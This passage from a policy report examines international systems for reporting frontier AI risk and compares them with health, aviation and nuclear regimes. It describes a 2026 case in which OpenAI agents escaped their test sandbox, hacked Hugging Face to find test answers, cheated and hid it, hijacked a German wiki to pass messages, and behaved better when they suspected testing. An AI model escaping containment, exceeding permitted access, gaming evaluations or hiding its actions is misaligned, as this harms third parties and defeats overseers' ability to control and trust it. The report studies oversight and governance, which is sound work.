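The assessment resembles the Joint External Evaluation in health, because a government volunteers for it and works with outsiders on the answers. It is less demanding, since no visiting team scores the country against a fixed standard. It can show whether Bangladesh has the laws and skills to cope with AI that mostly comes from abroad, which is useful because most countries will buy frontier AI rather than build it. But it does not cover the problem that frontier AI poses for other countries. A country that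 builds frontier AI is not asked to list its most capable models, or to say what went wrong when it tested them.

### Reports from companies

Some companies that build advanced AI report on it publicly, without going through a government. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created a form for companies and other organisations to explain how they follow the code. The form came into use in February 2025.

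The OECD released version 2.0 in May 2026. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, describe its seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
3. reporting openly about systems;
4. running the organisation and handling incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing where it came from;
6. research and investment;
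7. advancing human and global interests.

These subjects are much closer to the dangers of frontier AI than anything in the Council of Europe's or UNESCO's reports. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in the whole of 2025. The OECD has widened the framework to include smaller firms and organisations that use advanced AI without developing it, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that more frontier developers are reporting.

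The new version combines tick boxes with written answers, which should make organisations easier to compare. The health scores suggest that identical ticks could hide very different practices. For example, two companies might both tick a box to say that they test models for dangerous abilities before release, even if one gives 20 specialists two months to do it and the other gives two engineers an afternoon. The written answers may reveal the difference, but they are also self-reported.

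Reporting is voluntary, and the framework gives the OECD no right to enter a company or test its models. The main safeguard is publication, which lets an employee, a rival or a researcher who knows that an answer is false say so. This is a "fire alarm" in Koremenos and Raustiala's terms, and it works only if somebody outside management knows the facts and dares to speak. A company that has just had a serious accident can also choose not to submit a report. Some national and regional laws require companies to report serious AI incidents, but those reports go to domestic or European authorities.

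Companies' reports could still help to check governments' reports. If a government told other countries that all its developers tested for dangerous abilities, but one of those developers left the question about such tests blank in its own report, the two reports would conflict. Matching reports would be weaker evidence, because the government may have got its information from the company, as American regulators largely did with Boeing.

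### Scores from outside

Researchers can also assess governments without waiting for them to report. The OECD.AI Index measures countries' progress in implementing the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, which asks governments to invest in AI research, prepare workers and promote trustworthy AI, among other things. The index therefore covers general AI policy. A high score would not mean that a country's AI systems are safe, just as a high score for epidemic preparedness does not mean that a country will handle an epidemic well.

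Outside assessments may also rely on governments more than the word "outside" suggests. The OECD's policy database, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, accepts entries from officials named by their governments as contacts, and OECD analysts then update the entries. This is an efficient way to track hundreds of policies, but a government that wants to look active has an incentive to submit a strategy it has not yet funded.

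The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. Researchers at the Beijing-based organisation used public information and 22 indicators in six groups.

Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. ICAO's auditors found a similar pattern in aviation, where governments have improved their laws and manuals more than their ability to fix safety problems.

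The assessment uses public information, so it needs no one's permission, but this also limits what it can reveal. A country would score badly if its testing were excellent but secret. It could score well with a good law that nobody enforces, because outsiders can find a law more easily than they can discover that inspections aren't happening. The assessment includes a warning not to treat its results as a ranking. It also leaves out military AI, as the Council of Europe did.

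The findings also call for care because the project's contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies with an interest in how countries regulate AI. Its leaders come from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and the University of Cambridge. The corporate involvement does not make the findings wrong, and the one on incident reporting is unflattering to the governments concerned. Another team could check the findings by scoring the same countries on the same indicators.

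### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI synthesises existing research in an annual report rather than collecting national reports from governments. According to its website, governments promised to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025. It has 40 expert members and covers only non-military AI. It can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one it issued in September 2026. In Fournier-Tombs's classification, the panel's work is a global assessment by the UN.

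The panel can ask governments for data but has no power to demand it. Its mandate is to assess existing research. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so a government could ignore a request without breaking any rule.

Governments also chose to keep their distance from the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute over this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The resolution they adopted was vague and did not say how the panel would set its own rules.

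The AI panel's independence makes its conclusions more credible, because no government can remove a sentence it finds awkward. By contrast, governments must approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six or seven years. However, the AI panel is not free of every interest, as Oweke notes that four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

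Governments report their emissions to a separate body under the UN's climate treaty, not to the IPCC, and scientists can then use those reports. AI now has a scientific panel, which also does not collect national reports, but there is no treaty that supplies the panel with national figures.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

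According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel said that governments have to rely on sources that change quickly and often conflict, and on perspectives that may not reflect local conditions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

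The panel's synthesis helps most when sources conflict, because its 40 experts can judge which studies deserve more weight. It helps less with the other gaps. If nobody has studied how AI affects hospitals in Bolivia, the panel has nothing to synthesise, whereas a report from Bolivia's government might describe what officials have seen. The panel also cannot use evidence that companies and governments keep to themselves. An early warning may be a single strange test result in a laboratory, long before anyone writes a paper about it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, so even if researchers publish quickly, it may not mention their work until months later.

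### Joint testing by national institutes

Several governments can produce their own evidence about AI through bodies that test advanced models, often called AI safety or security institutes. A network of these institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

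In a joint test, institutes choose a model and agree on the questions and settings. Each institute runs the test separately, and then they compare results. For their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model from Meta whose files anyone could download. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The American and British institutes also worked together in late 2024 to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

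A second institute could verify a measurement by repeating it instead of relying on somebody's account of it. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeds at 10% of 200 hacking tasks. Chance alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. If one institute measures 12%, it has broadly confirmed the company's figure. If another measures 28%, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company may have understated the danger, but the institute may also have given the model more time or better tools. The institutes would need to compare their methods before accusing anyone, which is why exercises on seemingly technical details are useful.

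The World Internet Conference also puts coordinated testing first among its proposals for cooperation, so that countries have evidence they can compare and review. However, the existing exercises test models and were not designed to check what governments report. A testing institute is also part of its government, so if it publishes a reassuring result about a domestic company's model, other countries are still relying on that government's word. They get an independent check only when a foreign institute can run the test too.

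Foreign institutes can test an open model like Llama without anyone's permission. To test a closed model, they need access from the company, and the company or its government may refuse, citing commercial secrecy or national security. China, which builds some of the strongest open models, was not among the network's founders, but members can still test those models. Unreleased models are harder to check because an institute, like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, could check everything it was shown and never learn about another model.

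## A cross-border AI incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some safeguards to get an accurate measurement. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

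Both companies are American. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Hugging Face as based in New York, so the breach may have crossed a border only through its users and the other online services involved. In a separate incident that more clearly crossed a border, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

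### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
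| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts it down | OpenAI's incident responders, then the software's maker |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
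| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe | |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to contact Hugging Face again, and the two compare evidence | Both companies learn that the agents were OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four other services | The public |
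| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns of the warnings in May and June |

Three warnings each reached someone at OpenAI before the break-in, but the people in charge of incident response either did not know that the agents were leaving messages for one another or did not understand what this meant. Similarly, in an outbreak, a district hospital may see strange cases that the ministry hears about too late.

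The company's first statement was more flattering than its later report. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alarm on 19 July, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI recognised the connection with Hugging Face only when it got in touch about exposed login details. The statement also did not mention the earlier warnings. OpenAI had known of the connection for only a day and called its findings preliminary, so it may not have been concealing anything. Still, anyone relying on the company's account had to wait another 36 days for the information most important for prevention.

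Governments learned of the breach in different ways. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) adds that the FBI knew before OpenAI noticed anything. According to Foo (2026), European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before going public, which would mean the Commission knew by 21 July. The officials said the same of Anthropic, which had just disclosed break-ins by its own models. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

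Several important facts do not appear to be public:

- **When OpenAI first told an American authority.** A spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the date is missing.
- **Whether the United States warned any other government.**
- **Which other countries the agents reached.** OpenAI calls one affected service "Organization 1" and does not identify it.
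- **What OpenAI's managers made of the early warnings.** METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated, according to Mission Local.

The outside review also covered a short period, from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, or from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither period includes May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened that month.

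### The rules on reporting AI incidents

Two laws and one voluntary framework might have applied:

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | OECD common framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | Developers of frontier models | Nobody |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No fixed recipient |
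| How fast | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No deadline |
| Must a government tell another country? | No duty to tell countries outside the EU | No; the state may tell the federal government | No |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the European duty in full. OpenAI has signed the code of practice. If its five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach, a report was due by 25 July. The Commission apparently heard sooner than that, though an informal briefing is not the same as a written report.

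It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI's first statement contrasts it with the "pre-release" model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. A company could hardly escape the duty for a released model just because an unreleased one did most of the damage. The Commission does not seem to have publicly settled the question.

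Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover general-purpose models.

OpenAI filed a European incident report about the German wiki. The Commission would not say when, although the date determines whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Outside researchers had found the hijacked site, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, according to The Next Web. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines give companies a stronger reason to disclose incidents they know about, but cannot make them report incidents they haven't noticed.

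The Commission can also request information without waiting for a report. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The incident did not lead to a report under California's SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents tried to hide that they were cheating, so one could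 argue that the exception for evaluations did not apply. Even then, the state would have had to find that the deception greatly raised the risk of catastrophe.

Even a report to California might not have reached anyone abroad. The state may share incident reports with the federal government, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report about the incidents reported to it, according to CalMatters (2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This requirement covers models before release, but the summaries concern what a company expects to happen and would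 not alert anyone to a breach.

The OECD's framework is a common list of details for describing an AI incident, so that reports from different countries are comparable. The Commission tries to align its own rules with the framework. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is a summary that software wrote from a news article. It appeared four days after OpenAI's announcement, and governments could have read everything in it in the press.

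### Applying the outbreak rules

The International Health Regulations do not cover AI, but their four-question notification test is easy to adapt. Two "yes" answers would oblige the government to notify an international body within 24 hours. The first two questions, whether an incident is serious and whether it is unexpected, are enough to decide this case:

| Date | What somebody knew | Serious? | Unexpected? | What the US government would have had to do |
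|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were active where they should not have been | Not yet | Yes | Nothing |
| 5 July | Agents had controlled part of OpenAI's internal systems | Arguably | Yes | Perhaps notify, if it had known |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Assess within 48 hours and notify within another 24, so by 19 July |
| 20 July | The agents were OpenAI's | Yes | Yes | Send an update once it found out |

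Under these rules, other governments would have received a warning by 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The warning could not have named the source, but the health rules do not require a diagnosis either. Unless the FBI had learned more, the warning would have added little to Hugging Face's public statement. The governments receiving it could at least have asked AI companies in their own countries to check whether any agents were missing.

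States must also tell WHO when they learn of a danger in another country. A similar rule for AI would have given the European Commission 24 hours to report the incident after OpenAI briefed it, so a second government could have done so even if the first did not.

The health rules offer no solution for the seven weeks between late May and 16 July, when OpenAI held the relevant knowledge. They rely on hospitals to tell the authorities about strange cases, which national laws usually require doctors to do. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and California's reporting threshold was too high, so a strict deadline for the government would have changed nothing before the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report its 5 July discovery to officials within 24 hours, the officials would have known five days before the agents entered Hugging Face, though they might not have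 stopped the tests.

### Applying the duty to warn of a nuclear accident

The convention on early notification covers nuclear accidents whose fallout may cross a border. Applying it to OpenAI takes four steps:

1. **Is the activity covered?** The convention lists types of nuclear facility and covers companies as well as governments. An AI version would have to list test environments for unreleased models, which the EU's rules may leave out.
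2. **Has anything escaped?** The nearest equivalent is the moment when agents reached the internet, around 26 May and again on 8 July. Both dates fall before the break-in, so this test could give an earlier warning than one that waits for damage.
3. **Could it matter for another country's safety?** An attack by one American company's agents on another American company might not count. If the agents could have altered models that hospitals or banks abroad download, it might. The German wiki is the easier case for foreign contact, but nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.
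4. **Whom should the state warn?** Weather forecasts show where fallout will go. An agent on the internet can reach almost any country, so the duty would cover either every government or, if officials waited for a known victim, very few.

The nuclear convention requires immediate notice, but it cannot make a company report to its government. At Chernobyl the plant's managers misinformed Moscow, but foreign detectors still picked up the fallout. Hugging Face was in roughly the same position as the Swedish plant at Forsmark, because it found the intrusion before the source did. But Hugging Face had good security staff and AI tools for analysing attacks, whereas on the German wiki the agents wrote about 18,000 posts and none of the monitoring in place caught them.

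### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research but cannot demand data, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, the panel therefore still depended largely on what OpenAI had chosen to release.

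The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long expected this to require three things: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three came together in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and no human directed the individual steps.

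The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the incident in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. The more serious one is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warned that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports across borders.

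The brief reviews how other risky fields manage failure but makes no recommendations. Panel member Qinghua Lu pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but added that these may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

The comparison with medicine fits the early warnings well. Hospitals collect reports of mistakes that harmed nobody, because the same mistake may kill someone next time. OpenAI's alarms in May and June were similar near misses, and none of the deadlines in California or Europe clearly covered them. The comparison with aviation reveals a weakness in the outside review, because an airline normally cannot exclude its safety management from a crash investigation. Even in aviation, though, ICAO's audits found that accident investigation was the weakest subject.

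### Disagreement with the panel

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief blames the model for what a company did. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather hold companies liable than search for technical fixes. They also object to the brief's language, such as its claim that, to help the group, agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is plausible text and does not prove what the agent intended.

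The panel had anticipated part of this. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' training and deployment choices. It also discusses liability, but notes that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

OpenAI's own report supports both sides. People at OpenAI decided to let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June, and to restart tests two days after the company found a serious compromise. But OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which made cheating more common. Tucker and colleagues can describe this as a system doing what its maker rewarded, while the panel can call it misalignment because OpenAI did not want the behaviour it was rewarding. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies.

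Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, raised a different objection, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties could make the panel more lenient toward the companies, which would fit the complaint that it plays down corporate blame, but they do not show that anyone changed the brief. To judge how much blame OpenAI deserves, the panel would have needed to know who received the early warnings and why the tests continued, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate the company's response.

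## Which lessons carry over to AI, and the proposals built on them

Most proposals for national reporting on AI risk draw on an existing system, such as outbreak reporting, aviation audits or nuclear inspections. Those systems have run long enough to show which parts are worth copying and which would probably fail again.

### The older systems compared

| System | What states report | Who checks | What becomes public | What follows a bad report | Known failure |
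|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic preparedness | Yearly self-scores on 35 indicators | Outside experts, if the state invites them | Self-scores and outside evaluations | Sometimes aid; no penalty | Early self-scores were about 20 points too high by outside standards |
| Outbreaks | Dangerous events, within 24 hours of assessment | WHO compares outside reports and asks the state | Outbreak notices | Travel bans, sometimes aid | China was slow to report SARS |
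| Aviation safety | Answers to 790 questions | ICAO's auditors | Audit scores, but not self-assessments | A plan to fix problems; other states may ban airlines | A high American score did not reveal the faults in approving the 737 MAX |
| Nuclear power | A national report every three years | Other governments, on paper | Most reports, but not the debates | More questions three years later | Reviewers did not learn of the tsunami risk at Fukushima |
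| Nuclear material | Stocks, movements and sites | IAEA inspectors | General conclusions, but few details | Referral to the UN Security Council | Iraq hid a programme away from its declared material |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories and defence programmes, yearly | Nobody | Some states' forms | Usually nothing | The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme |

Only ICAO and the IAEA routinely send their own staff to examine states that have a duty to accept them. They can also reach a conclusion that the state disputes. Governments reviewing another state's nuclear safety report can hardly do that if the group decides by consensus.

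### What went with more accurate reports

The best evidence on incentives concerns offers of help to states that report. African countries reported meningitis more often once a report could bring subsidised vaccine, while their measles reports showed no similar change. This evidence covers only one disease on one continent, but it is the closest thing to an experiment in the record of these systems.

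Precise questions probably help too. The health scores that governments gave themselves moved close to those from outside evaluations when WHO switched to a scale with five described levels. However, WHO's own staff produced the figures, and the agreement later weakened.

The evidence that outside sources of information are useful comes from individual cases. Swedish detectors picked up the fallout from Chernobyl, and laboratory samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. These cases show that outside evidence can expose a false account, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the dangers that stayed hidden.

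Regular audits keep official scores closer to current performance, since many repeat audits lower a state's score. However, outsiders cannot compare the audit results with the state's self-assessment because it is unpublished.

Penalties have a mixed record. The threat of an airline ban gives a government a reason both to improve its oversight and to postpone the audit. Saudi Arabia's vaccine rule for pilgrims probably discouraged some countries from reporting meningitis.

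There is little evidence that open societies report more accurately, although the health comparison left out governments that never invited evaluators.

A system for monitoring AI risk based on this record would have states answer narrow factual questions, help those that answer honestly, and give outsiders some way to learn the same facts, though all three are harder to do with AI.

### The lack of an agreed standard

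ICAO's auditors can mark an answer "not satisfactory" because governments had agreed on aviation standards decades before the audits began. Frontier AI has no such standards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists separate safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and describes the indicators for monitoring models' safety as immature. Two governments could therefore both report that they had no dangerously capable models and mean different things by "dangerously capable".

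Questions about capacity are easier to agree on because they can have yes-or-no answers. For example, a government can report whether it has a legal right to see a company's test results and whether it used that right last year. A first form could therefore ask about powers, staff and recent decisions before experts agree on how to measure a model's danger. The answers would show whether a government could notice a problem, though they would not show whether a problem existed.

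### Companies hold the facts

Health ministries run laboratories and aviation authorities license pilots, so they already hold much of the evidence themselves. AI companies, however, train and test their models privately, so governments know mainly what the companies tell them. Japan's nuclear regulator learned of the most alarming tsunami estimate only four days before the Fukushima disaster because the power company had withheld it.

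A national AI report would likewise depend on what companies had told the government. A treaty could require every government to report within a day and still yield no information if national law let companies withhold it.

### How quickly reports go out of date

A party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety submits its report seven and a half months before the review meeting. Meetings are three years apart, so the most recently reviewed report is 43½ months old by the time the next one begins. A report that old may be acceptable for a power plant that runs for 60 years, but an AI company that released a new leading model every four months could release ten in that time.

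The World Internet Conference complains that international rules take years to negotiate while AI changes monthly or even weekly. A yearly form like WHO's would be better than a three-year report but still slow. ICAO's continuous monitoring is a more useful precedent because states are supposed to update their information as things change. For AI, a government could update its report whenever a company in its country began using a much more capable model, even if only internally. Internal use matters because the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

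### Models that suspect a test

Unlike aircraft, which fly the same way under inspection, advanced AI models often suspect that they are being tested and may behave better when they do.

Suppose a model would break a safety rule in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of the testers' runs, they will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

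The true rate in ordinary use is more than three times the roughly 2.8% measured in the test. A second institute that repeats the test will get about the same result, so the two governments will agree on a wrong figure. Joint testing can expose a company that misreports its results, but it cannot correct an error that every tester shares.

This is less of a problem for tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can solve hacking problems, because the model would have to fail on purpose to distort the result. To show how a model behaves, a national report would also need evidence from real use, including incidents and near misses. It should state how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, so that readers know how far to trust the result.

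### Secrecy in the countries that matter most

Nearly every country has airlines and outbreaks, but a few countries, above all the United States and China, build most frontier AI. If 188 out of 190 states sent perfect reports and those two sent nothing, the response rate would be 99%, but the reports would miss most of the danger.

These two countries also have the strongest reasons for secrecy. A rival could use an honest account of a model's abilities to copy it, or of its weaknesses to attack it. Iran has similarly argued that information it gives nuclear inspectors could be misused. Extra money encourages poor countries to report outbreaks, but it would hardly interest either government. They might value information about each other's accidents, since a failure in one country could soon happen in the other, but only if both believed what they received.

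### National reports to the UN panel

Fournier-Tombs, writing in The Global Observatory, suggests that governments could assess their own AI risks and send the results to the UN's scientific panel, which would combine them into a global picture. New national bodies, such as AI institutes or ministries, would carry out the national assessments. She expected the panel to begin with its own global assessment, as it did in July 2026, and thinks it could add national ones later. She also considers having an outside observatory, perhaps at the OECD or UNESCO, assess countries instead.

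This proposal is the cheapest and the easiest to start. Fournier-Tombs also insists that the method stay comparable from year to year, so that people can see whether policies are working. This is sound advice, because health scores moved a lot when WHO changed its reporting form.

However, the plan has the same weakness as the yearly biological forms, because nobody would have the power to check the answers. Reports would also be hard to compare without a common list of risks. A research database at MIT lists about 1,600 risks, and each government could choose to report on the ones that made it look good.

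The panel could make the reports more useful by asking every state the same few questions, comparing the answers with company reports, foreign test results and known incidents, and publishing any contradictions. This would give governments some reason to report carefully, though it would not amount to verification.

National reporting on AI risk would need support from governments that disagree about much more basic questions. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs of the first Global Dialogue found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek common ground on priorities before a UN review in September 2027. National reporting could be one of those priorities, but nobody has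 committed to it yet.

### Incident reports modelled on outbreak reports

The International Health Regulations are a popular model for AI because they cover sudden events that cross borders. The World Internet Conference cites them as a precedent for sharing warnings. It also proposes that companies and research institutes share risk assessments at key stages of a model's development. In an emergency, several countries could jointly suspend dangerous research or stop a company from releasing a model.

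This version cites the outbreak rules as an example but sets no reporting threshold, deadline or single office to receive reports. The threshold matters because documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to OECD data cited by the World Internet Conference. At the 2024 rate, an international office would receive more than 20 reports a day, most about harms that other countries can do little about. States could filter reports with the four questions they already use for outbreaks, perhaps adding a list of events that must always be reported, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment.

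A good scheme would also need a deadline for companies. If a company had 24 hours to tell its government, and the government had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to warn other countries, the warning would arrive within four days. OpenAI found on 5–6 July 2026 that agents had taken over one of its internal services, so other governments could have heard by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This assumes that American officials would have considered the discovery serious enough to report.

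Of all the proposals, incident reporting best fits the speed of AI. It also lets outsiders report, so a company attacked from abroad can disclose the attack even if the country where it began does not. But if governments responded to honest reports by banning the reporting country's AI, the system would repeat the worst feature of outbreak reporting. South Africa lost its flights after reporting Omicron, and the health regulations did not prevent it. An AI agreement could at least limit emergency restrictions to the affected model and make them expire after a few weeks unless the government that imposed them publishes new evidence.

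### Certification backed by trade limits

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a much stricter system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would examine whether each country regulates civilian AI well enough, and would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

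Under the plan, an international organisation would examine national regulators, as ICAO does, while national officials would continue to deal with companies. Trager and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk of foreign inspectors taking trade secrets home. Governments with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Enforcement is the most original part of the proposal. Normally each government is tempted to let others bear the cost of a trade ban. Here, a country could lose its own certificate if its laws did not enforce the ban, so members could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

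One of the proposal's models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other governments visit a country and grade both its laws and how well they work. FATF publishes the results and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" for closer monitoring, or on a blacklist in the worst cases. Banks and investors then become more cautious. In 2021 economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

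FATF has persuaded many governments to pass laws. By its own count in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but many still struggled to use them effectively. ICAO found the same gap between rules and practice in aviation. In 2016, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on who really owns companies. The country's other grades kept it off the grey list, but foreign banks would have been very unlikely to shun the dollar even if the country had been listed.

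The threat of exclusion works only if the certified countries are a large enough market. Take a country that earns $100 billion a year by selling AI abroad, where meeting the standard would cost $20 billion:

| Share of its AI exports that certified countries buy | Cost of staying out | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | Stay out |
| 20% | $20 billion | No difference |
| 40% | $40 billion | Join |

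Trager and colleagues say that a small group may have to start the scheme. A small group would find it easier to agree but would have less leverage. If the United States stayed out, other countries would have to give up some of the world's best AI systems or abandon the ban.

The import rule would also be hard to apply. A carmaker might have used an uncertified foreign model to write a few lines of a car's software, and a border official could not tell this by inspecting the car. The rule would be more practical if it covered only AI services and advanced chips at first.

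Certification deals best with companies' control of the facts, since a country could lose its certificate if its regulator had no right to see test results. It also depends most on an agreed standard, and Trager and colleagues say states should apply it only once they have enough consensus on one. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked for Microsoft, which would have to follow such rules. Certification by country would suit a large company better than direct inspection would, though that does not make the argument wrong.

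### An IAEA for AI
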